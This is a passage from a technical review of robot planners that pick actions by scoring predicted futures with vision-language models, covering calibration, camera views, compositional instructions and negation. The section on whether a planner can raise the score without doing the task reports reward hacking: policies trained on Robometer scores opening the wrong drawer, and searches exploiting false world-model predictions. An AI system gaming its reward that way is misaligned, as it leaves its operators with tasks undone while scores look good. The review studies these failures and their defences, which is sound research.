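Li and colleagues rank candidates without applying a threshold. This avoids the offset problem, but the planner always chooses one, even if every candidate would knock the cup off the table. It also cannot determine from the score alone whether the task is complete. On WISER, the researchers used the gripper's contact state instead of the language score to decide when the robot should stop picking up a cube and start placing it.

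A planner could compare the present scene with its predicted futures and stop when no future scores higher. But the present scene's score would come from a real camera image and the others from a predictor's output, and the two kinds of score could have different offsets. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) reports a similar problem with a CLIP model that searched a collection of text documents and screenshots. The search-quality score was 0.22 when all the documents were text, 0.02 when 99% were screenshots, and above 0.22 when all were screenshots. The few text documents in the mixed collection caused the drop, because they resembled the text query more closely than the screenshots did, regardless of topic.

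Baumli and colleagues used competing descriptions for their yes-or-no reward, which solves part of the threshold problem. Their probability formula cancels any offset that raises the score of every description equally. Offsets that differ between descriptions remain, so the threshold still has to be checked against real successes and failures.

### What the camera can see

Moving the camera to the opposite side reduced GWM's successes in the simulated tabletop test from 70 in 70 trials to 65. All five failures were on the instruction to pick up "the yellow object", a banana. From that side, the banana looked small and distant, and the gripper cast a shadow over it. GWM made the same mistake each time, so repeating the decision would not have corrected it.

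Li and colleagues report the margin for each choice, which is the average cosine of the chosen object's candidates minus the average for the runner-up's candidates. They also tried scoring each candidate from both cameras and averaging the two scores. The table shows five of the 14 instructions.

| Instruction and target | Main camera | Opposite camera | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fruit (banana) | 0.104 | 0.014 | 0.057 |
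| The yellow object (banana) | 0.105 | 0.002, wrong object | 0.053 |
| The puzzle toy (cube) | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.069 |
| The round container (bowl) | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| The box with the colour of a tomato (red bin) | 0.007 | 0.029 | 0.016 |

The banana's margins are much smaller with the opposite camera, including for "the fruit", where the choice was still correct. For the other three targets in the table, the opposite camera gives the larger margin. With the main camera, every choice was correct, but one margin was only 0.007.

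Averaging the two cameras' scores corrected the mistake and produced 70 successes out of 70. It worked because the opposite camera's error was small compared with the margin by which the main camera was right. With averaging, the smallest margin among the 14 instructions was 0.015, about twice the main camera's smallest. But for many instructions the average had a smaller margin than the better camera alone, so averaging mainly protects against a bad view. It needs no retraining, but it requires a second calibrated camera, and each candidate must go through the model twice. It also cannot help if both cameras miss the object.

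The camera view mattered less on the real arm. The robot succeeded in 36 of 40 trials with one camera and 34 of 40 with another at shoulder height, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers tried averaging only in simulation.

A fixed threshold would also be hard to set, because the correct object's winning margin ranged from 0.007 to 0.105 even with the same camera and scene.

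### How well do generative judges measure progress?

In WISER and the tabletop test, the candidates are all competent motions aimed at different objects. A search must also rank attempts that complete only part of the task. The best recent measurements of how well models rank such attempts are for generative VLMs.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, asked 14 general-purpose VLMs to rate the progress of 2,390 real robot recordings from 1 to 5. People had already checked the correct ratings. They also tested the two RoboReward models, which specialise in this task. Each model rated a recording several times, with the instruction reworded but its meaning unchanged. A contradiction means that at least one wording led to a failing score (1 or 2) and another led to a passing score (4 or 5). The table covers the 834 recordings with the most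 demanding rewordings, which turned an action into a description of its result or the reverse.

| Model | Average error | Recordings with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.02 | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 1.06 | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion | 0.91 | 26% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion | 0.45 | 11% |

An error of 1 is not small on a five-point scale. If the right answers were spread evenly, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2, and most of the general-purpose models are only modestly better than that. RoboReward is much better, but its developers also assembled the benchmark's recordings and labels, which may favour it. None of these models is from the newest generation, and greater size alone did not reliably make the scores more stable.

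Much of this error might not hurt a planner. If a different wording raises every candidate's score by one point, the order stays the same. But Jeung and colleagues also had the models choose the best recording from a set. Among models with similar average errors, those with fewer contradictions chose recordings with more real progress. Wording therefore seems to affect which attempt ranks first as well as the general level of the scores.

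Chen and colleagues compared their probability-based score with human completion labels for the stages of 130 real tasks, a stricter standard than frame order. With the open model Molmo2-8B, the score still followed progress, while GVL's percentages had almost no relation to it. In LAGO's tests on OGBench Scene, distance to a predicted target also followed the order of events more closely than the scores from Robo-Dopamine, a large generative judge. For "lock the window", the value-order correlation was 0.97 for LAGO and 0.69 for Robo-Dopamine, but only LAGO had trained on demonstrations from that environment. As with Robometer, a score that follows frame order in successful recordings may still rank failed attempts poorly.

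None of these results shows how well the cosine score of a large video-language embedding model measures partial progress. GWM's 93% on WISER doesn't show this because it comes from ranking finished motions.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The two sides could test their scores on one shared set of true futures. The set should include Kingdom, OGBench Scene and WISER, so that neither side chooses all the tasks. None of the instructions should appear in any system's training data.

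1. For each task, sample 3,000 action sequences as CEM would, add a few finished demonstrations, and carry all of them out in the simulator.
2. Record each outcome as a short video from two cameras, and let the simulator record success and partial progress.
3. Score every video with Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, WeMM-Embedding, Perception Encoder, fine-tuned LIV, and the distance to LAGO's predicted targets.
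4. Give the embedding scores intermediate descriptions as well, and test LAGO with only its final target, to separate the effect of subgoals from the effect of the scoring space.
5. Rank random subsets of 12, 300 and 3,000 futures, and check how often the first one succeeds and how much real progress the best 10% make.
6. Repeat the ranking with predicted futures.

This would be slow because the embedding model is large, but it would still be feasible. At the speed Li and colleagues measured for GWM, scoring 3,000 futures for each of 100 tasks from one camera would take about 13 hours.

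If Qwen3-VL-Embedding ranks 3,000 futures nearly as well as 12, the poor results LAGO reported for language scores came from weak embedding models, and planning directly on similarity is sound. If it ranks 12 well and 3,000 poorly, embedding scores are useful for choosing between finished proposals, but a search needs a target in the world model's own space. LAGO's distance may also fail on instructions it was not trained on. In that case, its advantage in Kingdom came from training on the same 30 goals, and neither approach yet has a score that can guide a search from a new instruction.

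## Can a planner raise the score without doing the task?

Any learned score will sometimes rate a failure too highly. A planner that picks the highest-scoring future therefore tends to pick one that the score overrates, and comparing more futures makes this worse. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

### How a search selects errors

Suppose a planner compares 16 candidates, and only one puts the cup on the plate. Without errors, that candidate's cosine with the instruction would be 0.015 higher than the others'. Each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. These numbers are illustrative, but some margins in GWM's tabletop test were about this small.

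Each wrong candidate would beat the right one only about 14% of the time. But the right candidate has to beat all 15, and the largest of 15 such errors averages about 0.017, which is more than the right candidate's lead. The right candidate therefore comes first only about 42% of the time. With 8,000 wrong candidates, the largest error would average about 0.038.

The GWM tabletop system reduces this problem by averaging the scores of all candidates aimed at the same object. Suppose the 16 candidates are spread evenly over four objects, and all four candidates for the right object have the lead of 0.015. Averaging four independent errors halves their standard deviation. But if a shadow on the object changes all four of its scores by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce that error. The table shows how often the planner would choose the right object.

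| Errors | Highest single score | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for every candidate | 84% | 96% |
| Shared by an object's four candidates | 70% | 70% |

Different wordings of an instruction can share an error, so averaging their scores may not remove it. In a test with three cabinets, Li and colleagues averaged the scores for each instruction over five wordings. The planner chose the right drawer for five of six instructions, but for "the smallest cabinet", the middle cabinet's drawer still scored 0.022 higher than the right one.

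Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, derived a limit on the damage for a fixed set of N candidates. If σ is the scale of the errors that differ between candidates, the real cost of the planner's choice exceeds that of the best candidate by an average of at most

2σ √(2 ln N)

This limit grows by a factor of only 1.8 between 16 and 8,000 candidates. But CEM draws new candidates each round, and if a candidate survives because of an error in its score, CEM samples more like it in the next round.

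A failure can get a high score in three ways. The robot may reach a real state that resembles success, the world model may predict a success that will not happen, or the score may respond to something irrelevant, such as a written word.

### Real states that look like success

Fu and colleagues' agents held the gripper where it would be after opening a door, without touching the handle. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, measured how much such false positives hurt learning. They trained agents in three games in which success is rare: *Montezuma's Revenge*, the grid world Minigrid, and Crafter, a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft. Besides the game's own reward, some agents received a reward based on the cosine similarity between the current frame and an expert's instruction, and others received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

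| Added reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity to the instruction | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity with BiMI, and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Agents given the similarity reward did worse than agents given no added reward in all three games, even though the researchers had fine-tuned the scoring model on expert play. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received the similarity reward in large parts of the room and even for falling off cliffs.

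Huang and colleagues also started from a perfect reward and either removed some of the correct rewards or added small rewards in the wrong places. Removing rewards did less harm. Their remedy, BiMI, therefore gives a reward only once, when the similarity passes a high threshold, and gives a smaller reward for instructions that the model seems to recognise too often. It helped in two of the games. In a planner, the threshold would have the same drawback as any yes-or-no reward.

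Better scoring models do not necessarily solve the problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward. Success rose by about 10 percentage points, from 17.2%, but failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer also rose by about 11 points, from 14.1%. When the researchers instead trained on the simulator's true completion signal, success rose by about 14 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model had the same problem as Robometer.

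The effect also appeared when the team ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials per row.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Before training, Robometer's average score in simulation was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for failures that opened the wrong drawer, and 0.32 for all attempts. Most attempts achieved little and scored low. Training replaced these with behaviors that scored above average, including opening the wrong drawer.

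Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The usual accuracy figure, 85%, does not show this weakness because most failures were easy to tell from successes.

A CEM search could go wrong in a similar way. In the first round, most sampled futures achieve nothing. If the wrong drawer is easier to reach, futures that open it will make up much of the small group the search keeps, and later rounds will sample around them. Luo and colleagues ran one experiment closer to planning, in which training only selected among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen policy. One of the two training methods came to select mostly the inputs with the highest Robometer scores. Wrong-drawer failures then became dominant, and success fell.

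Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they trained agents on a CLIP reward, but they were looking for cases where the true reward fell while the CLIP reward rose. That check would have missed the damage in the drawer task, where both success and the score rose. Their agents also acted in the actual environment, so they could not raise their score through a world model's false predictions, as a planner can. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether a planner would exploit the same score.

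### Predicted successes that do not happen

A planner scores predicted outcomes, so its search can find actions that score well because the prediction is wrong. The direct measurements of this problem use goal images, but a language-goal planner with the same kind of predictor and search should be vulnerable to it too.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran CEM with DINO-WM on 148 problems in the Wall environment and executed the current plan after every round. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In one example, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

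A mistake in the training data explains much of this. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the stored positions, so the model underestimated how much an action changes the position. The search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's ordinary validation loss had looked normal. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM lost only 5% of the problems it had solved.

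The problem also occurs on tasks other than Wall. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven of them solved problems along the way but had lost between 14% and 68% of those solutions by the end. The other six, which included DINO-WM on PushT, lost at most 8%.

Jia and colleagues separated errors in the prediction from errors in the score. On Metaworld manipulation tasks, they measured how well the distance to the goal image distinguished successful plans from failed ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.94 when computed from real outcomes and 0.54 when computed from predicted ones. The score was good, but the planner applied it to inaccurate predictions. A search four times larger lowered the predicted distance in 108 of 112 tasks. Successes fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and rose from 27 to 34 with a second world model,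 a rise that could be chance.

More search can also help. On PushT, the larger search raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. Jia and colleagues examined 20 failures on a separate set of PushT problems. In 17, the model gave a known solution a lower cost than any of the 900 recorded candidates, so the planner would have chosen that solution if it had sampled it. *IMWM* (2026) reports that CEM can miss good actions even with perfect predictions.

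The benefit of more search often levels off. Feng and colleagues raised success in a point maze from 54% to 74% by giving CEM more candidates, up to 6,000 per round, but success then stopped rising. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) varied the search from 60 to 30,000 rollouts per plan and found that success levelled off on three of four tasks, at 68% to 86%. A plateau is much less harmful than the decline on Wall, but the remaining failures need a different remedy.

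In Tian and colleagues' tests, most exploited predictions showed ordinary scenes that the actions would not produce. On Wall and Cube, nearly all the predicted end states were as close to the training data as real frames are.

A planner that searches for a high language score might also find predicted features that match no real scene but that GWM's readout still scores highly. The WISER results do not rule this out, because the planner there only ranked 12 competent motions.

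### Words and other irrelevant features

CLIP-style models respond to text in images. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

A planner can exploit a label only if its actions change how visible the label is. If a box marked "cup and plate set" is equally visible in every predicted future, it should affect all the scores about equally. But if one motion turns the box toward the camera, that motion could outscore the one that puts the cup on the plate. Goal-baseline regularization would probably not help, because words that name the goal may move the image vector in the same direction as achieving the goal would. Li and colleagues did not test GWM with misleading labels, so how much they would affect a planner is unknown.

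There is direct evidence that another irrelevant feature, an object's starting position, can affect the score. In another of Luo and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy of nearly the same colour stood nearby. Robometer gave higher scores when the robot stacked the cube from the second of two positions, regardless of which cube was there. Training on Robometer's score raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% when the decoy was in that position, and lowered them from 18% to zero when the red cube was. The researchers had predicted both results from the policy's scores before this training.

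### What happened when CEM searched GWM's score

Li and colleagues' two CEM experiments are the best evidence that a search can use a language score without being badly misled. In both, the search chose only where on the table the gripper's movement would end. The gripper's final height and orientation were fixed, and a program filled in the path. CEM drew 30 samples in each of five rounds.

In the pointing test, printed photos of a dog, a panda, a banana and a strawberry lay on the table, and CEM found the named photo in all four searches. The pushing test required more precision. The robot had to push the named cube at least 3 centimetres with a fingertip 2.4 centimetres wide. It succeeded in 153 of 300 trials and never moved another cube. In the successful trials, the direction of the push was typically off by only about 4 or 5 degrees.

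CEM evidently did not exploit the score by targeting the wrong cube, because that would have moved the wrong cube at least sometimes. In some of the 147 failures, though, a fingertip close to the named cube may have been enough for a high score.

These searches also gave CEM little opportunity to find errors. A grid with five values per dimension has 25 points in two dimensions but 78,125 in the seven dimensions of a single V-JEPA 2-AC action. GWM's complete tabletop system offers even less opportunity because it ranks only 16 feasible motions per decision.

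### Which defences work?

A planner can limit its choice to motions proposed by a trusted source. In GWM's tabletop system, a planner using the language score can still choose the wrong object, but it cannot choose a bizarre movement.

Jia and colleagues tested this defence on Metaworld with goal images. Restricting the choice to action sequences from demonstrations raised successes from 45 to 78 out of 112 with DINO-WM and from 27 to 81 with the second model. The researchers had retrieved these sequences using the desired final position of the robot's hand, which a sentence does not provide, but most of the gain remained without it. The restriction itself seems to account for most of the improvement, because in a further test with 30 sequences per task, sequences chosen using the models succeeded about half the time and randomly chosen ones succeeded 45% of the time. The drawback is that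 the planner cannot find a motion that is not among the sequences it is given.

**Penalties for suspicious predictions.** The exploited predictions usually looked familiar, so penalising unfamiliar latent states would miss most of them. None of the novelty scores that Tian and colleagues tried reliably separated failing plans from successful ones. Their own method, the round-trip check, tests whether a prediction agrees with the planned actions. A small network estimates the total action needed to get from one predicted state to the next, and the planner adds a penalty if the plan contains a different amount. The table compares several remedies on Wall by how often the final plan succeeded.

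| Remedy | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search after its best round | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Correct the training data | 82% |

The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. For planners that rarely lost their solutions, it did not significantly improve success and sometimes seemed to reduce it. DINO-WM's success in the point maze, for example, fell from 100% to 92%.

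Planners that follow gradients can exploit a model's errors too. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes fine-tuning the world model on the trajectories that the planner produces. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) blocks gradients through the model's state inputs so that the optimiser cannot exploit errors there. All these remedies address prediction errors, so they don't help when the world model correctly predicts that the wrong drawer will open and that outcome scores well.

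**A second scorer** helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Averaging GWM's scores from two cameras corrected an error caused by a poor view. A second vision-language model might catch other errors, but it can also reject good plans. In an example from *RoboReward*, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that successfully pulled a drawer open. In the drawer task, Luo and colleagues tried subtracting Robometer's score for an instruction that named the wrong drawer, but the resulting score still ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes.

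The successful method changed the images that Robometer scored. After each attempt in the simulator, the researchers put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place, rendered the images again and scored those. A robot that had moved only the wrong object then got no credit for it. In the stacking task, wrong-cube stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the policies trained this way had 10.8% wrong-drawer failures, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training. A latent planner has no direct way to put one object back in a predicted state, so it would need another way to keep changes to unnamed objects from earning credit.

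**Replanning.** When the agent replans, a new camera image can show that a prediction was false. With DINO-WM on Wall, success reached 88% with replanning, although each search also stopped after 10 rounds, before the plans had begun to get worse. On Cube, with a different world model, replanning raised success only from 64% to 70%, and the round-trip check raised it to 81%. Replanning helps less when the score itself is wrong. If the robot has opened the wrong drawer but the score is high, the planner probably won't try again, even with a new image.

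### The missing experiment

Li and colleagues did not report how GWM's true success changes as a CEM search grows, but Tian and colleagues' procedure would be a good way to find out. Researchers would run a planner with GWM's score for 60 rounds of search in a simulator and execute its current plan after every round. They would start with the two-dimensional pushing task, then repeat the test with more samples and more freedom of movement, adding height, orientation and intermediate points. The scenes should include decoy objects and misleading labels.

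In each round, they would record the score of the predicted future, the score of the real outcome, and whether the robot did the task. Together, these measurements would indicate what went wrong.

| Predicted score | Score of the real outcome | True success | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | More search finds better plans |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | The search exploits false predictions |
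| Rises | Rises | Falls | The search exploits the language score |

At GWM's measured speed, a search with 300 samples in each of 30 rounds would take about 23 minutes. Running it on 100 problems would take about 40 hours on one graphics card, which is slow but feasible.

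## What happens with negation, relations and multi-step instructions?

A planner can often choose the right predicted future by recognising one word in the instruction. For "pick up the fruit", the score only has to rise when the gripper closes on the banana. But the meaning of a compositional instruction depends on how its words combine. "Put the red block on the blue block" and "put the blue block on the red block" contain the same words but describe different results. "Keep the cup off the plate" mentions the state to avoid, and "close the drawer, then wipe the table" also specifies the order of the two tasks.

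### How a vector can lose word order

Suppose a text encoder simply added up one vector per word:

t("red block on blue block") = t(red) + t(block) + t(on) + t(blue) + t(block)

This encoder gives "red block on blue block" and "blue block on red block" the same sum, because they have the same five terms, so both have the same cosine with every image. Researchers call this kind of encoder a bag of words. A planner that uses it would choose the same motion for both instructions and get at least one wrong, however good its world model is.

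An image encoder can lose structure in the same way. If it adds a vector for a red block to a vector for a blue block, a red-on-blue stack and a blue-on-red stack get the same image vector, so no sentence can match one better than the other.

*ReCLIP* (2022) included an early test of CLIP on rendered scenes of simple objects, using phrases that said one object was left of, right of, in front of or behind another. In one version, CLIP had to match a single phrase to one of two images, as a planner does when it compares two futures. CLIP's scores depended little on the spatial relation.

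### How close real encoders come to a bag of words

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh tested CLIP on synthetic images of two objects in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025). For each image, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "blue cube and red sphere" for a red cube and a blue sphere. On three datasets, it chose correctly in 50% to 56% of cases, where guessing gives 50%.

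They then tested each encoder separately by training a linear classifier for each kind of object to read the object's colour from the frozen vector. With eight possible colours, the classifiers were right for 96% of new images and 100% of new captions. These figures somewhat overstate how well CLIP links colours to objects, because the same method still reached 66% and 85% on encoders that the researchers had trained to act as bags of words. But CLIP's vectors clearly contain information about which colour belongs to which object.

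Both vectors can contain the information even though their cosine does not reflect it. In this invented example, the first number in each vector represents the objects and colours present, and the other two represent how they are paired.

| | Vector |
|---|---|
| Image of red on blue | (1, 0.2, 0) |
| Image of blue on red | (1, −0.2, 0) |
| Text "red on blue" | (1, 0, 0.2) |
| Text "blue on red" | (1, 0, −0.2) |

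Every image has an inner product of 1 with every text, because the images store the pairing in the second number and the texts store it in the third. All four vectors have the same length, so the cosines are equal too. Swapping the last two numbers of each text vector raises the inner product of the right pairs to 1.04 and lowers that of the wrong pairs to 0.96.

Koishigarina and colleagues learned a correction of this kind, a single matrix that multiplies the text vector, from captions with swapped words. On one of the synthetic datasets, it raised accuracy on new combinations from 58% to 95% without changing CLIP. A planner could add such a matrix with almost no extra computation, since it would apply it once per instruction. However, the matrix slightly lowered accuracy at naming single objects. It also can't restore information missing from the image vector, and the classifiers' accuracy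 on images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes.

### Benchmarks, and the problem of guessing from the text

Winoground, from 2022, was one of the first benchmarks built for this problem. Each item has two images and two captions that differ only in word order, and the model has to match each caption to its image. ARO, from the same year, tests attributes, relations and word order on a larger scale by having the model choose between the correct caption and an altered one.

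Critics soon pointed out that a model can sometimes spot the altered caption without using the image. Given "a cup on a plate" and "a plate on a cup", a text-only model will usually pick the more plausible caption. SugarCrepe, a 2023 benchmark, therefore uses fluent, sensible wrong captions written by a language model, and its items were filtered to reduce such biases. Results on SugarCrepe often include two text-only models as a check, as in *Visual Perturbation and Adaptive Hard Negative Contrastive Learning for Compositional Reasoning* (2025). *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) investigates biases in this whole family of benchmarks.

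*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) also cautions that many of the methods that do well on SugarCrepe were trained on COCO, the large collection of captioned photographs that SugarCrepe takes its images from. Koishigarina and colleagues trained their matrix on two different collections, which gives some idea of how much this overlap matters. Guessing gives 50% on all three tests below.

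| Test | CLIP | Matrix trained on COCO | Matrix trained on CC3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 69% | 68% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 82% | 78% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 62% | 74% | 68% |

The gain on SugarCrepe halves when the training images come from elsewhere, but most of the gain on ARO remains.

The critics' objection matters for planners because a planner keeps the sentence fixed and compares futures. A preference for plausible sentences raises every future's score equally, so it doesn't help the planner choose between them. A high score for choosing between captions may therefore overstate how well the same model would rank futures. Tests that give the model one sentence and several images, as Winoground and *ReCLIP* do, provide better evidence.

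### Negation

NegBench, the benchmark in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), tests whether a model can use the words "no" and "not". For the benchmark, a language model proposed objects that could plausibly appear in an image but don't, and an object detector confirmed that they were absent where a dataset lacked complete labels. In one task, the model being tested has to find images that contain one thing but not another. In the other, it has to pick the correct description from several that differ only in what they affirm or deny.

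*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on the second task. With COCO images, two CLIP models chose correctly 39% and 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. SigLIP, a newer model of the same type, reached 26%. NegCLIP, which was fine-tuned on captions with swapped words, reached 31%, so training on word order does not seem to help a model understand negation.

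If a planner's score didn't account for the word "not", the planner would do the opposite of what the user asked. Given the instruction "do not put the cup on the plate", it would score the future with the cup on the plate highest, because that future best matches the remaining words. This is worse than getting a relation wrong, which can still put the robot near the right objects.

Generative judges can also mishandle negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to negate questions from existing tests of image understanding, producing 7,379 two-choice questions. It tested 20 generative VLMs, which did much worse on the negated questions than on the originals. Performance fell as models got larger, then improved again only in the largest ones. Today's models are larger and newer, so they may well make fewer errors.

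### Can any single cosine represent all this?

Kang and colleagues argue that the geometry causes the trouble. They list conditions that an ideal space of unit vectors should meet. An image should be closest to texts that name its contents, pictures of the same object should stay close together, and the space should represent attribute binding, spatial relations and negation. They try to prove that a space which meets the conditions on content cannot meet the others.

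For attribute binding, the argument has three steps.

1. An image of two objects should be close to both objects' own vectors and far from all the rest. The best place for it is the sum of the two vectors, scaled to length one.
2. A red car should stay close to other cars but move a little toward the word "red". Its vector is therefore roughly (1 − δ) i(car) + p t(red), where i(car) is the vector of a typical car, t(red) is the vector of the word, and δ and p are small numbers.
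3. By the same reasoning, a black ball has the vector (1 − δ) i(ball) + q t(black).

Adding the two gives

(1 − δ)(i(car) + i(ball)) + p t(red) + q t(black)

A black car and a red ball give exactly the same sum, so the two images end up at the same point.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on step 2, which assumes that "red" moves every object's vector in the same direction. If redness moved cars and balls in different directions, the sums would differ. Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix could not have worked if CLIP's vectors followed the formula exactly. Step 1 is also stronger than a planner needs, because it requires the best possible position for an image's contents, while a planner only needs the right future to score slightly above the others.

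The negation proof is shorter. According to Kang and colleagues, the conditions force the vector for "not x" to be the exact opposite of the vector for x. The similarity between "not x" and "not y" then equals the similarity between x and y, because the two minus signs cancel. But "not a cup" and "not a plate" should be more similar than "cup" and "plate", since nearly everything is neither a cup nor a plate. This also shows why a planner can't handle "not" by reversing the sign of a score. The planner could then choose a future in which the robot's arm blocks the camera, since that may be the future least similar to "a cup on a plate".

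The proof also assumes that a text has one fixed vector, but GWM's goal vector depends on both the text and the current camera image. Its encoder could therefore resolve "the leftmost cube" to the blue one before any comparison. The cosine comparison would then only need to detect a blue cube. Kang and colleagues show how structure can be lost, but not that GWM must lose it.

Researchers have begun to test embedding models of the kind GWM uses. *CORE* (2026) evaluates nine of them, including the 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of a Qwen embedding model, on NegBench and on COLA, a test of which attribute goes with which object. To improve composition, the paper proposes training the embedding model to imitate the rankings of a reranker, a slower model that scores a text and an image together. This approach treats composition as a remaining weakness of embedding models and the reranker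 as better at it.

### Whole and split instructions on WISER

Every WISER instruction asks the robot to pick up one thing and place it on another. Li and colleagues found that GWM's planner did better when a program split the instruction into two parts and used one at a time.

| Score used | Right cube | Right picture | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 92% | 76% | 73% |
| One part at a time | 99% | 88% | 87% |

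A likely reason is that each predicted clip covers only three seconds, while an episode lasts up to six. A clip of the arm reaching for a cube therefore shows only part of what the whole sentence describes. The name of the picture is then a distraction, because the arm has not yet gone near the picture.

Splitting was easy here because every instruction follows the template "Pick up the X and place it onto the Y", so a program can split it by pattern matching. Splitting also doesn't help every model. InstructVLA, the best of the fine-tuned robot policies, fell from 47% to 30% when it received the parts instead of the whole instruction, presumably because it had trained on whole ones.

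The same benchmark provides the best evidence that GWM's score can use relations. About half of the instructions identify the cube by its position, such as "sandwiched between purple and grey". The planner picked up the right cube in 99% of the test tasks. If the score reflected only the colours named in that phrase, the planner would tend to pick up the purple or the grey cube.

But these relations only identify an object in the present scene. In "put the red block on the blue block", the relation describes the result, and either block could go on top. WISER has no such instructions, since a robot can't place a picture on a cube. Mahmoudieh and colleagues found that off-the-shelf CLIP failed as a reward for stacking blocks or placing one to the right of another, though their model was much smaller.

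### Margins in the simulated tabletop

GWM's 14 tabletop instructions include two with a negation and two with a spatial relation. The planner got all of them right, but in some cases the chosen object had only a narrow lead over the runner-up.

| Instruction | Target | Main camera | Opposite camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a toy nor a container | banana | 0.094 | 0.019 |
| Closest to the bowl that is not red | cube | 0.023 | 0.016 |
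| Between the cube and the banana | bowl | 0.015 | 0.005 |

The clearest failure came in the three-cabinet test, where the wrong drawer scored 0.022 higher than the right one for "the smallest cabinet". The planner chose correctly when the instruction identified the cabinet by colour, or as "the largest" or "the middle" one. Finding the smallest cabinet requires comparing all three, whereas colour can be identified from one cabinet alone.

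The large margin for "neither a toy nor a container" counts against the simplest bag-of-words model, which would have favoured the toy and the container. But it is limited evidence that the score handles negation, because the robot had only three objects to choose from (a banana, a puzzle cube and a bowl), so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

The banana may also have had an advantage unrelated to the wording of the instructions. With the main camera, all four instructions for the banana had margins between 0.091 and 0.105, whether they called it a fruit, something yellow, something to eat or neither a toy nor a container. No instruction for the cube or the bowl had a margin above 0.054. With the opposite camera, three of the banana instructions had margins of only 0.014 to 0.019, and the planner chose the wrong object for the fourth, "the yellow object". The size of the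 margin depended more on the object and the camera than on the wording. If motions toward the banana score well by default from the main camera, the planner could choose the banana even when the instruction is unclear.

A control would help separate these explanations. If the planner still chose the banana for "pick up the object that is a toy or a container", or just for "pick up the object", its success with the negated version would be little evidence that it can handle negation. Li and colleagues don't report such a control.

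The "between the cube and the banana" task has a similar weakness. V-JEPA 2-AC, which received a goal image and no sentence, also succeeded in all five trials, because it chose the bowl whenever the robot had to pick something up.

### Instructions with an order

Many household tasks end in the same state whatever the order of the steps. If a robot has to wipe the shelf and then put the books back, a picture of the result can't show whether it wiped the shelf first. A planner that scores only the last predicted state has the same limitation, even with a perfect language model. It has to score the whole sequence of predicted states, or another component has to keep track of which step comes next.

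Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024) tested the first possibility with *ViSTa Dataset*, which contains more than 4,000 videos from a virtual home, Minecraft and the real world, with step-by-step descriptions. The videos range from single actions to sequences of several actions. CLIP, the video-language model ViCLIP and the generative model GPT-4o all recognised objects well but failed to understand the sequential tasks. Only GPT-4o's performance was appreciably better than trivial. These models are now two years old, so the result is more useful for deciding what kind of test a score should pass than for judging current systems.

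Strohm and colleagues tried the other possibility in their pushing task. When their language-goal head, which turns a sentence into a target latent state, received only a description of the final state, the push rarely succeeded. They then gave it three sentences in turn, changing the sentence every 7 steps of a 20-step episode. The first was an instruction to move the pusher behind the red object, in line with the green zone. The second was to push the object halfway, and the third described the object at the zone. For comparison, they also gave the planner pictures of the same three stages.

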